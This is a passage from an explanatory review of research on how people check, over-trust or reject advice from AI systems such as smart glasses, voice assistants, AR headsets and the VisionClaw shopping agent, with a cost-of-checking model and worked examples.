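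Shared mistakes also appear outside medicine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In one condition they judged alone, and in another they saw a label from GPT-4 marking the praise as effective or not. The researchers chose the examples so that the label was right 80% of the time.

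| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on these items with a wrong label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on such items with no label | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Rejected a right label | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy over all items with labels | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy over all items with no label | 69.6% | 71.4% |

By the usual definition, the tutors' overreliance was 66%. But they got about half of the items that the model labeled wrongly wrong without any help, so the wrong labels added about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people. When the model also gave a written explanation, people accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. This is worrying for voice assistants, which can give fluent explanations, though these participants read the explanations on a screen.

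### People who give up on an algorithm

The tutors were too sceptical of a system that was right four times out of five. They rejected more of its wrong labels than the lay people did, but also more of its right ones, and were less accurate overall.

Many studies have examined this opposite mistake. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered people a statistical model's forecasts of outcomes such as how well business students would perform, with a chance to earn money for accurate predictions. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose its forecasts than those who hadn't. This held even among people who had seen the model do better than a human forecaster. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find some algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest in highly trained experts such as doctors.

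The radiologists, by contrast, accepted most of an AI's mistakes, and one likely reason for the difference is feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned the true outcome after each forecast, so they could see how far off the model had been. The radiologists presumably judged one scan after another without finding out which suggestions were wrong. The chatbot experiments described earlier fit this explanation, since a record of bad advice put participants off only when somebody told them the correct answers.

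The decisions also differ in scope. Participants in the forecasting experiments decided in advance whether to rely on the model for a whole series of forecasts, which makes a general judgment about its quality more likely, whereas a radiologist reading a scan only has to decide about one suggestion. The same person could refuse to buy an AI pendant after reading bad reviews, then accept whatever a borrowed one said about the next train.

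If visible errors drive people away, then the buyers who returned the Humane pin, which had obvious faults, behaved much as this research would predict.

### Is it reasonable to defer to a system that is usually right?

Much of this deference is arguably reasonable. Someone who accepted every label from Chen and colleagues' model would have scored 80%, better than the average participant in any of their conditions. The students in the flight simulator also did better with the aid than without it, despite the errors it caused.

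The simulator figures give a rough estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. Each event the aid handled correctly raised a student's expected number of right responses by about 0.13 (11.2 ÷ 88), and each event it got wrong or missed lowered it by about 0.52 (6.2 ÷ 12). The gains and losses would cancel out if the aid failed on about 20% of events. The real aid failed on 12%, so it helped overall. This estimate assumes that students would have behaved the same way with a worse aid, but they would probably have watched the gauges more. It also counts every error equally, though shutting down a healthy engine is worse than pressing a button late.

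Even so, the students would have done better to glance at the gauge after each message and press the button only if the reading confirmed it. That would have kept most of the benefit and avoided the commission errors. The argument for deference is stronger when checking is slow or difficult, as it often is with a language model's output.

Raees and Papangelis argue that accepting everything from an accurate system is not appropriate reliance, because the person is complying without distinguishing good advice from bad. Someone who never makes that distinction won't notice when the advice gets worse, or when they have moved on to a subject the system handles badly. For a question about the weather, though, it seems reasonable for a user to want only the right answer and not spend time practising telling good advice from bad.

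The more accurate an assistant is, the less often occasional checks will reveal a mistake. Imagine a wearer who asks 20 questions a day and checks one answer at random. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the wearer will find a mistake about every five days, which is often enough to stay wary. If it is right 99% of the time, the wearer will find one about every hundred days, while another 19 wrong answers go unchecked. The second assistant is still better, since it gives 20 wrong answers in a hundred days instead of 400. But its wearer has much less opportunity to learn what its mistakes look like, and may stop checking altogether after more than three months of finding nothing wrong.

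The case for deference also depends on knowing roughly how accurate an assistant is, and accuracy varies more than users might guess from a confident voice. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) asks models difficult factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of admitting it didn't know, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

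Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 out of 100 hard questions, but differ in how often they answer the other 30 wrongly instead of admitting they don't know. With a rate of 4%, the first gives about one wrong answer and admits ignorance on the other 29. With a rate of 59%, the second gives about 18 wrong answers, so a fifth of everything it asserts is false. The gap would be smaller on everyday questions, which are mostly easier. But believing whatever the assistant asserts works well with the first and badly with the second, and a wearer may not know which model the device uses. The rate can also change a lot between versions. Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so an owner whose device switched from one to the other would have had good reason to change how much they checked, if they knew about the switch.

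## Is advice from glasses or a voice checked less than advice on a screen?

How much people check advice probably depends on how hard it is to check. In one experiment, people wearing a headset accepted about twice as many wrong suggestions when the images were spread through the building around them as when they saw a flat map. But the flat map was in the headset too, so the result doesn't show that people check advice from a headset less than advice on a phone.

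### What a check costs

Imagine a woman baking a cake who asks her assistant how much baking powder to use. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer would waste $2 worth of ingredients. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth 10 cents to her on average (5% of $2). She will check if that costs her less than 10 cents in time and trouble:

p × L > c

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance of error, *L* is the loss from an unnoticed error, and *c* is the time and effort of checking.

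If the answer is on her phone, she can tap a link to the recipe. That takes about 8 cents' worth of effort, so she does it. If the answer comes through an earpiece while her hands are covered in dough, she would have to wash and dry them, find her phone and look up the recipe. That might take 40 cents' worth of effort, so she doesn't bother, even though she trusts the assistant equally in both cases.

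Trust can have the same effect. If she bakes a run of good cakes and comes to believe that only 2% of answers are wrong, a check is worth 4 cents and she stops checking even on her phone. A device can therefore reduce checking by making checks harder, raising trust, or both. A questionnaire about trust would not measure the effect of harder checks.

Not checking is sometimes sensible. Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and the baker makes 100 cakes. Checking every answer on her phone would cost $8 and save $10. With dough on her hands, checking would cost $40 to save the same $10, so she is right to accept five spoiled cakes. But if she skips the phone checks because she wrongly thinks the error rate is 2%, she loses $10 to save $8. She could avoid that mistake with a better idea of how accurate the assistant is. When her hands are covered in dough, she needs an easier way to check.

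Checking is also more worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If advice has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 40-cent check is worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than $8. We would expect the same woman to wash her hands and look up a medicine's dose.

The model assumes that a check catches every error. If she would notice only half of them, a check is worth 5 cents and isn't worth making even on the phone. People also don't do sums like these, and the cockpit studies suggest that someone with a demanding task may not think of checking at all.

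Wearing a device can also make advice easier to check. Unlike the baker, whose evidence is in another room, a traveller whose glasses direct him to platform 4 can glance up at the departures board. That is easier than looking up from a phone with a suitcase in the other hand.

### Choosing a coffee machine through the walls

*Augmented reality* (AR) lays computer images or text over a person's view of the real world. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, found that AR made advice harder to check. They had predicted that it would make checking easier, because the user no longer has to match a map to the building around them.

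The study's 32 participants, aged 18 to 28, stood in a two-floor building wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset. They had 20 seconds to decide which of four imaginary coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, counting both the walk and the queue. For example, a machine 40 metres away with one person waiting would take 55 seconds, 40 for the walk and 15 for the queue.

In some rounds the headset showed a flat floor plan with the machines and queues marked on it. In others it gave a kind of X-ray vision, showing a full-size model of the building's interior with the machines as cubes behind the walls and human figures queuing beside them. Participants tried both displays, with and without suggestions from an AI. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that in each set of eight, five pointed to the best machine, two to a middling one and one to the worst. Participants earned one point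 for choosing the best machine, half a point for a middling one and nothing for the worst.

| | Flat map | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 3) | 0.72, or 24% | 1.41, or 47% |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 5) | 0.84, or 17% | 1.63, or 33% |
| Median score with suggestions | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Median score without suggestions | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Average time with suggestions | 12.1 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

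(The percentages are approximate, because the researchers left out rounds in which people ran out of time.)

People probably made some of the wrong choices in the X-ray view on their own, since they did worse there even without suggestions. But the AI also influenced them. Their median score was 0.20 higher with a right suggestion than with none, and 0.16 lower with a wrong one. With the flat map, suggestions made no clear difference, whether right or wrong.

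With the X-ray view, people accepted wrong suggestions more often than they would have by picking machines at random, and they rejected right suggestions about twice as often as they did with the flat map. Liu and colleagues describe the problem mainly as overreliance because of the first result. But if the X-ray view had only made people trust the AI more, they should have rejected fewer right suggestions. An increase in both kinds of mistake fits better with a display that made suggestions hard to judge. Accepting every suggestion would have earned an average of 0.75, slightly more than the median participant earned with the X-ray view.

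The interviews are consistent with this. Some participants couldn't count the people in a queue because the figures overlapped. Others thought a machine just behind a wall was close, when the route to it was long. With the flat map, 22 of the 32 said they usually chose for themselves before looking at the AI's suggestion. With the X-ray view, people often started from the suggestion, which saved them from working out the distances. Checking therefore took more effort and was less likely to find an error.

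Trust may also have played a part. Several participants said the suggestion seemed more believable when it appeared as a realistic object in the building. But people were equally confident in their choices with both displays, so they could not tell from their confidence that they were doing worse.

It is less clear whether the X-ray view also made people think less. They took longer with it overall, partly because they had to turn around to find the machines. After the researchers subtracted the time people needed to find the first two machines, decisions with AI suggestions took 11.2 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the flat map. Liu and colleagues suggest that people were relying on quick intuition. However, they subtracted search time only from the X-ray view, because they couldn't measure it for the map. People may also have spent some of that search time weighing up the first machine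 while they looked for the second.

The X-ray view had one clear advantage over the map: participants made fewer mistakes when they had to point to the machine they had chosen. Someone leaving a burning building needs to know which way to walk as well as which exit to choose, so the better display may depend on what the user has to do after deciding.

Both displays were in the same headset, so the experiment shows that the layout of advice matters, but it doesn't show whether wearing the display does. Glasses that show a line of text on a lens may be closer to the flat map. The AI was also a poor one, wrong three times in eight. The participants were new to X-ray vision and under time pressure, so more practice or time might have narrowed the gap.

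### Following instructions in a headset

People can miss an error even when the correct information is right beside it. *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, reports two studies in which people mixed coloured water on a laboratory machine with pumps, sensors and six vessels. Participants wore a Microsoft HoloLens 2 headset, which displayed a manual and tracked where they looked.

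In the first study, 18 people had only the manual and another 18 also had an AI assistant, which answered questions aloud and in a chat window. All the guidance was accurate. Trust was moderate and steady, at about 3.5 out of 5 in both groups after the first of three tasks. People with the assistant came to rely on it as their main source. During the first task, they looked at the chat window for an average of 224 seconds and at the manual for 151.

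In the second study, 18 new people had both the assistant and the manual. This time the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps in the first task. The manual was correct, and the headset displayed the relevant page next to the chat window. Nobody told the participants to expect mistakes.

Eleven of the 18 followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. As a group, the 18 followed 21 out of a possible 54, or 39%. Looking at the next window takes very little effort, so the effort of checking can't explain most of these mistakes. People may not have suspected anything, or they may have looked at the manual and missed the difference.

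The eye-tracking results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. During the task with the errors, people who followed at least one wrong instruction looked at the manual for an average of 333 seconds, compared with 289 for those who followed none. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that looking at the manual for longer helped anyone avoid following wrong instructions. Looking without noticing would also fit the attention research, in which some people called up the right information but didn't take it in. However, Rejc counted a wrong instruction as followed whether or not the person had first checked it against the manual, so the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

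Rejc found that, over all three tasks, people who trusted the AI more spent more time looking at the chat window and less looking at the manual. The correlations were modest, at about 0.3 for the chat window and -0.3 for the manual. Rejc interprets less time on the manual as less verification, which is plausible. But people also look at a manual to find out what to do next, so time spent looking at it isn't a clean measure of checking.

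The errors seem to have lowered people's trust in the assistant. Average trust fell from 3.1 before the first task to 2.6 after it, and stayed there through two more tasks in which every answer was correct. Rejc compares the 2.6 with the 3.5 that people gave the accurate assistant in the first study, a gap of 0.9. However, the two groups differed by 0.4 before they started, so the errors may account for only about half of the gap.

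People who trusted the AI more also followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59. This doesn't establish that trust made them careless, because the correlation uses trust scores from after the task, when people who had spotted the errors had reason to rate the assistant lower. Before the task, trust scores were 3.1 for those who went on to follow a wrong instruction and 3.0 for those who didn't. Afterwards they were 2.9 and 2.2. At least part of the correlation probably comes from errors lowering the trust of those who noticed them, although with only 18 people the difference in the decline could be chance.

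Neither study compared the headset with a screen. People might have followed just as many wrong instructions from a chatbot on a laptop beside the machine.

In *From Following to Understanding*, Zhang, Yan and Suzuki (2025) studied how to make people think more about instructions shown in a headset. Sixteen novices made pour-over coffee and built a simple circuit while wearing an Apple Vision Pro, which displayed each step as text. For one of the two tasks, they also saw a short question under some steps, such as what would happen if they used a different roast of coffee.

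Trust was 4.9 out of 5 for the coffee task and 4.5 for the circuit task. Six people said they trusted the instructions completely, and two said they had never doubted them until they failed the task. Thirteen of the 16 participants noticed that clear instructions without questions led them to carry out steps automatically. Some waited for the water to boil when they could have started the next step. One set the scale to zero without realising that he would need it to measure the water.

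High trust was reasonable here because the researchers had adapted the steps from published guides and refined them. They planted no errors, so the experiment can't show overreliance. The scores also apply only to fixed instructions, not to a chatbot's answers, which people might have doubted more.

People scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on a quiz about the task when they had seen the questions. They also tapped on words in the instructions about 69% more often to get more information. Twelve of the 16 participants disagreed that the questions were a mental burden.

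When people tapped for more information, the explanation came from the same system as the instructions, so reading it wasn't an independent check. If the system had been wrong about the water temperature, its explanation might have been wrong too. But someone who knows why the temperature matters has a better chance of noticing that an instruction makes no sense. Researchers could next plant an error and test whether the questions help people catch it.

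The participants disagreed about how much they wanted to understand. One compared the instructions to satellite navigation, which frees a driver's attention for other things, and expected to use that attention to watch videos or chat with friends. Another worried about what would happen if the system gave the wrong instructions or stopped working.

### How blind users check what an app tells them

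Laboratory tasks last about an hour and participants have little to lose, so blind people who use AI to find out what is around them are a better guide to everyday checking. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people in the United States kept a ten-day diary of their use of Be My AI, a phone app that describes a photograph and answers questions about it. They recorded 363 exchanges, mostly at home and when they weren't in a hurry.

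Using the app is somewhat like using audio-only glasses, though the app isn't a worn device. The user hears an answer about their surroundings and can't check it by looking. How users checked answers depended on the kind of question.

| Type of task | What people trusted | How they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object or a way out | Less than in other tasks, especially for distances and walking | Touching the object, using a cane, trial and error |
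| Describing a scene | Plain facts and the overall scene, but not measurements or, at first, colours | Asking again, or comparing answers from other AI tools |
| Identifying an object | Food, clothing and other low-stakes items | Asking again, or asking a sighted person about medication |
| Reading text | Opinions differed, but people generally accepted text that fitted their expectations | Less checking, except for things like medicine labels and medical reports |

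These patterns fit the cost-of-checking model fairly well. When people were looking for something within reach, they checked by putting out a hand. When the answer concerned medication, an error could do serious harm, so they were willing to find a sighted person. When they were reading the controls on a microwave or washing machine, they had no easy way to check and the stakes were only moderate. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that a few people typically accepted wrong answers about these controls.

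People often caught an error because it clashed with something they knew. When the app gave the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. If the date had been wrong by only three days, she would have had no reason to doubt it. Such errors are missing from users' own reports, as they are from the product reviews, so the finding that most exchanges met the user's goal doesn't show that the answers were right.

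Some of the checks were also weaker than they seemed. One person asked about colours several times and grew more confident when the answers matched. Repeating a question can expose a random slip, but a model that consistently confuses navy with black will repeat the mistake. Another person heard that a dog bed cost $699.90 and asked whether the price was $69.99. The app then gave that price, which was correct, but it isn't clear whether it had read the label again or just repeated his figure. Touching an object or asking a sighted person doesn't have this weakness, because the evidence doesn't come from the AI.

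New users may check less than experienced ones. One woman using this kind of app for the first time said she had no problem trusting AI, given the results she was seeing. The study had few participants, so this is only an anecdote, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues cite earlier reports of people accepting answers readily before they learn the common errors.

The diary study mainly examined how people phrase their requests, and its evidence about checking comes largely from interviews. It doesn't report the share of answers that people checked in each type of task, or the share that was wrong, and it has no sighted comparison group. Sighted people wearing smart glasses could usually check answers more easily, although they might do so less often than a blind person who has learned to be careful.

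### Does hearing an answer make it harder to check?

A spoken answer is harder to check than a written one in some ways. The listener can't skim it or look back at an earlier sentence. A written answer can put a link beside each claim, but a spoken one can at most name the source, and the listener then needs another device to look it up. A phone search for a plumber might show ten names with their ratings, while a voice assistant would probably recommend one or two, so the listener couldn't compare them with the rest.

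Exchanges with Be My AI show how slow listening can be. In a typical diary entry, the user contributed 10 words and the app 160, which would take about a minute to say at an ordinary pace, though many blind people set their phones to read faster. Users found the replies too long and wanted ways to shorten them. One man checking his clothes before going out would have been happy to hear only that there was no stain and he was good to go. Such a reply is convenient, but like the dinner host's answer about the train, it leaves out details that might have revealed a mistake.

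Listeners may also not notice when spoken advice leaves something out. One diary participant asked the app to read a large restaurant menu and found that it repeatedly left out whole sections. She suggested that it list the sections first, so that she could choose one and wouldn't miss any. A sighted diner can see that the menu has a page of desserts, but a listener may not know it exists if the app skips it. The flat map in the coffee experiment had a similar advantage over the X-ray view, because it showed all four machines at once.

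On the other hand, follow-up questions are easy to ask by voice. The baker can ask, without washing her hands, where the baking powder figure came from. That could expose a weak answer, but she would still be relying on the assistant's account of its own sources. This check would work better if the assistant could read out the relevant line of the original recipe.

People do react to a voice assistant's mistakes when they notice them. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, interviewed 12 users, collected 199 examples of failures from 107 people and ran a survey. After a failure, users often stopped giving the assistant that kind of task for a short time, then resumed. They often regained trust by using it for simple tasks, such as playing music.

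This is a reasonable test of whether the assistant can hear properly but a poor test of whether its facts are right, because playing a requested song requires different abilities from answering a question about medicine. In the model, a failure raises the user's estimate of *p*, and a few successful songs may lower it again without the assistant becoming more accurate.

The failures that damage trust aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones. Baughan and colleagues found that users were fairly forgiving when an assistant woke up by mistake or misunderstood an ambiguous request, but less forgiving when it wasted their time by listening after they had finished speaking. All three failures are easy to notice, unlike a wrong year in a fluent answer.

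The users' return to their assistants may not conflict with Rejc's study, where trust stayed low after the early errors. Rejc's participants rated their trust within a single session of up to 90 minutes, while people at home had longer to forget or forgive. The users may also have gone back because the devices were convenient, without trusting them as much as before.

None of these studies compared how people respond to the same answers in speech and in writing. Rejc's assistant used both at once, so the effects of voice and text can't be separated. Liu and colleagues compared two visual displays, and Zhang and colleagues compared instructions with and without questions. The diary and the voice assistant study each cover only one form. They are evidence that people sometimes accept errors or return after failures, but not that people would have behaved differently with a screen. None of the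 five studies randomly assigned people to use the same assistant on either a phone or a worn device.

An experiment to separate the effect of hearing advice from the effect of wearing the device would need at least four groups: text on a phone, speech from a phone, text on glasses and speech from glasses. If it compared only a silent phone with talking glasses, either the voice or the wearing could explain a difference. Everyone would get the same answers, some of them wrong, and the researchers would record each time someone looked something up. They would also have to decide when the advice arrives, since [unrequested advice](#) may have effects of its own, and use the same voice throughout, because a warm voice could change how attached people feel to it.

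Half of each group could do the task with their hands free and half with their hands full. If people check spoken answers less because of the effort of checking, those with free hands and a phone within reach should check them nearly as often as written ones. If they still check spoken answers less, the researchers could look at how likely people thought an error was, to see whether the voice had made them more trusting.

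Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong answers on a phone and 50% on glasses. If each person gets one wrong answer, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer people if each got several wrong answers, but Rejc's participants trusted the assistant less after only three. Spreading the errors over several weeks would be more realistic and would show whether people who check carefully on the first day still do so a month later.

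## What changes when the assistant is always on, speaks first and acts?

In the experiments on glasses and voices, people carried out every task themselves. An assistant in daily use may also be always available, offer unrequested advice, and carry out tasks itself. Each of these takes a different decision away from the user, and a device can do one without the others.

A man packing for a trip to Oslo with an assistant in his ear all day can ask whether he needs a coat as soon as he wonders. He still decides whether to ask, but asking now takes less effort than working out the answer, so he may stop trying to work it out himself. If the assistant speaks first and tells him to expect rain, it has selected what to bring to his attention, and he may gradually stop asking himself what he has forgotten. If it orders him an umbrella, it has also selected the model, price and delivery date, and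 he may learn of a bad choice only when the parcel arrives.

VisionClaw, a research system for smart glasses, is always on and can act, but it waits for a request, so *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison of proactive assistants. *AI for Service* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Alpha-Service, a prototype that does speak first. A small model monitors the video from the glasses for chances to help, and a larger one then analyses the scene. In one demonstration, it advises a blackjack player on whether to take another card. The demonstrations are case studies, so they don't show how often players would follow bad advice.

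When an assistant is always on, sessions also have no natural end. In *The Pen* (2026), people who tried an ear-worn assistant for separate tasks felt that taking it off clearly ended the help. This made them feel more in control but took some effort.

### When silence sounds like approval

A chatbot is silent when nobody has asked it anything, but users can easily take silence from an assistant that is supposed to speak up about problems as a sign that there aren't any. A cook whose glasses have already warned her about a hot pan and a missing egg might assume that the next step is going well because she hears nothing. The students in Skitka's flight simulator seem to have made this kind of assumption when their aid failed to flag an event.

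A device's visible activity may encourage the same belief. Older adults interviewed for *Wearing Trust* (2026) took unrequested reminders from health wearables as evidence that the device was sensing and thinking on their behalf. One participant couldn't explain a wearable's graphs but said, "I feel it is analyzing a lot of things." Another suspected that devices whose displays rarely changed weren't calculating anything. So people may trust a device's silence mainly after it has shown signs of monitoring them.

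Current systems give users little reason to defer to them. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) examined models that follow someone cooking or repairing something through a head-mounted camera and have to report when a step is finished or has gone wrong. Mistake detection is usually scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On one test, the best published system scored 0.27, while a timer that ignored the video and raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step scored 0.373.

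On a second set of cooking videos, most of the small models never raised an alarm. Qwen3.8-Max, a far larger model, raised one in 53% of the steps that contained no mistake. Chen then trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, matched for elapsed time so that the model had to use the picture. It distinguished finished steps from unfinished ones in at least 90% of test pairs, but recognised mistakes in only about 76%, where guessing would give 50%.

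An assistant's silence can be weak evidence that the user is doing a task correctly. Suppose a cook makes a mistake in 20 of 100 steps. Her assistant flags 6 of those mistakes and gives false alarms in 8 of the other 80 steps. It stays quiet in the remaining 86 steps, 14 of which contain a mistake. The chance of a mistake is therefore 16% when the assistant is quiet, compared with 20% overall. If the assistant caught 18 of the 20 mistakes, the chance during silence would be about 3%. If it never raised an alarm, the chance would stay at 20%. During a quiet stretch, the cook can't tell which of these three assistants she has.

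The camera may also have missed the relevant thing. Gao and colleagues describe a person who asked a collar-worn and handheld assistant about a watch several times and concluded that the watch wasn't on the table. It had been outside the camera's view.

### Help offered at the first sign of difficulty

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tried to detect when a person needed help. Its 32 participants, aged 19 to 43, answered general-knowledge questions at a computer. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal and mental load, and software tracked hesitant mouse movements. When the estimated load passed a threshold, the system offered help in a box on the screen. Participants who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

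Each person answered 20 questions with each of three versions. The versions gave the same kind of help and differed only in how the threshold for offering it changed after each question. The well-timed version became quicker to offer help after someone got a question wrong without help, and slower after someone declined an offer. The mistimed version did the opposite, and the third changed at random.

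| | Well timed | Random | Mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of help in 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Average acceptance rate | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |

Good timing raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points over random timing, or 1.4 more correct answers out of 20. The paper also reports a rise from 41% to 62%, but the 41% comes from a calibration round that everyone did first, so practice may explain some of the rise.

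The well-timed version had access to the correct answers and used them to adjust its threshold. In daily life, an assistant in a pair of glasses can seldom check whether the wearer was right, so its timing would probably be worse.

In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants favoured help that the system initiated, and three wanted more control over when it appeared. Thirty said the offers didn't disrupt them. People could decline each offer and chose which words to ask about, so they were endorsing fairly restrained proactive help. They might be less receptive to an earpiece that announced answers.

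Several participants had begun to wait for help by the end of a roughly hour-long session. One relaxed during a block of questions because "I knew the AI would help me anyway." Another kept waiting in a later block for an offer that never came. The system stayed silent because the estimated load was below the threshold, but the participant thought help was late.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues worry that such users may put off using their own judgment, but they don't report how many people waited or whether waiting lowered their scores. They also planted no wrong explanations, so the study measures whether people took up help, not whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

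### From a spoken request to an item in the cart

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moves the third kind of decision, how to carry out a task. It connects Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Google's Gemini Live, a model that takes in live sound and pictures, and to OpenClaw, an agent program that can use a browser, email, files and household devices.

In one example, a woman wearing smart glasses holds up a used water filter and says, "If the reviews look good, add this to my cart." The glasses send sound and about one compressed picture a second through her phone to Gemini. Gemini can reply aloud or pass a short written description of a task to OpenClaw. Here, OpenClaw searches Amazon, chooses a listing, adds it to her cart and reports the result to Gemini, which tells her that the filter is in the cart.

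| Step | A possible mistake | A chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera captures the filter | Her thumb covers the model number | She reads the number aloud |
| Gemini interprets the request | It takes "this" to mean the jug behind the filter | Gemini names the product and waits for a yes |
| Gemini writes the task | It leaves out the model number | Gemini reads the task back to her |
| OpenClaw picks a listing | It treats 3.9 stars as good, or chooses a similar filter | Gemini gives her the rating, model and price first |
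| OpenClaw changes the cart | It adds two packs | OpenClaw compares the cart with her request |
| Gemini confirms | "I've added the filter" leaves out the details | She asks for the model, quantity and price |
| She pays on a screen | She doesn't look at the order | She compares the listing with the old filter |

Most of the checks in the middle of the table depend on software that pauses and reports what it is about to do. In the process Liu, Lee and colleagues describe, the spoken confirmation comes after OpenClaw has acted, and the glasses have no screen to show the listing. Participants in both their studies wanted more feedback so they could review, interrupt or edit the work.

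Small error rates also add up across the steps. If each of the five steps before the confirmation succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, the right product would reach the cart only about 86% of the time. The woman would hear much the same confirmation whether the product was right or wrong.

She can still stop a purchase while it is in her shopping cart, but she can't stop an email that has already been sent. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, point out that a user can retry a question after a wrong answer, whereas an unauthorised purchase or a false entry in the system's memory can affect the wearer and other people long afterwards. Gao and colleagues cite a demonstration in which inputs to glasses linked through a phone to a car could trigger actions in the car without an adequate check that the user had authorised them.

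In the laboratory study, 12 people used three set-ups to make a note from a receipt, draft an email to a paper's author, look up a book and control a lamp. The set-ups were VisionClaw; OpenClaw on a phone, which could act but couldn't see; and glasses with Gemini, which could see but couldn't act.

| | VisionClaw | Phone agent | Glasses that couldn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total time for the four tasks | 342 seconds | 392 seconds | 541 seconds |
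| Tasks completed correctly | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Receipts noted correctly | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Confidence that the system did the tasks correctly (out of 7) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

VisionClaw saved time overall, though it was slightly slower than the phone agent at controlling the lamp. The study had so few participants that the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Liu, Lee and colleagues attribute the receipt failures mainly to the difficulty of capturing small print. The other set-ups also gave people more reason to read the receipt themselves, either to dictate it to the phone or to write the note. VisionClaw read it for them, which removed an opportunity to notice a wrong price.

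Average confidence was nearly the same in all three set-ups. People rated their confidence for all four tasks together, so we can't tell from the ratings whether those with faulty notes knew the notes were faulty. One participant said "you will always have to double check".

All 12 participants completed the book task correctly with VisionClaw, but the task had an exact rule: add the book to the cart if its rating exceeded 4.5. The woman with the filter said only that the reviews should "look good", so the system had to decide what counted as good and whether the reviews met that standard.

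Four of the researchers also wore VisionClaw in their daily lives in February and March 2026, for an average of about 14 days each. They made 555 spoken requests, 19% of them about shopping. OpenClaw took an average of 3.2 actions per request, such as opening a web page or saving a file, and took 27 for one request. The median wait for a reply was 12.2 seconds. Waiting bothered the researchers less than it did on a phone because they could carry on brushing their teeth or cooking, but they were also less able to see what the agent was doing.

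The wearers didn't trust the agent to make purchases or email important contacts unless they could check the details on a screen. When it went quiet, they often couldn't tell whether it was still working or had failed. One called the chance of a command succeeding a "lottery". But the agent once caught a wearer's mistake when it pointed out a duplicate item in a cart.

The researchers had built the system and knew its weaknesses, so they may have been quicker than ordinary owners to insist on a screen and more patient when the system failed. Their usage figures count requests but don't show how many wrong actions they missed.

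### Satellite navigation as longer-run evidence

A few weeks is too short to find out whether constant help weakens a skill. Drivers have had constant guidance from GPS navigation for much longer. It is available on every trip and announces each turn without being asked each time, although the driver still steers.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, found that drivers with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without help. They asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, detailed questions to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested how well the drivers found their way around virtual mazes. One test rearranged the paths, so drivers did well only if they had learned where objects lay in relation to landmarks, rather than memorising turns such as "go left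 at the pyramids".

Such a difference could arise because poor navigators buy more GPS devices. Dahmani and Bohbot therefore retested 13 of the drivers about three years later and found that those who had used GPS more in the meantime had a steeper decline in spatial memory. A perceived poor sense of direction also didn't explain why some drivers used GPS more. They conclude that GPS use probably caused the decline.

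The evidence for that is thin. The follow-up was unplanned and reached only about a quarter of the original group, and participants estimated their hours of use from memory. People can also feel they have a good sense of direction without having one. *How is GPS used?* lists several other studies in which people who depended more on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction and more anxiety about finding their way. This could be because people lose the skill without practice, or because weak navigators tend to seek help.

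*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older drivers who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. This may be because they developed their skills before GPS became common. The study also linked GPS use to driving mobility, so the guidance may help some people keep getting around.

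Navigation is also a narrow skill. The mazes tested memory for places, so the results can't show whether a wearer would become worse at judging a bargain or a medical claim. A general assistant might harm any one skill less, because its owner uses it for each only occasionally, or it might affect many skills a little. The results apply most closely to a wearer who follows spoken directions every day. Like Bainbridge's out-of-practice operators, that wearer may become worse at spotting a wrong turn.

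### Prompts that catch mistakes, and prompts that people resent

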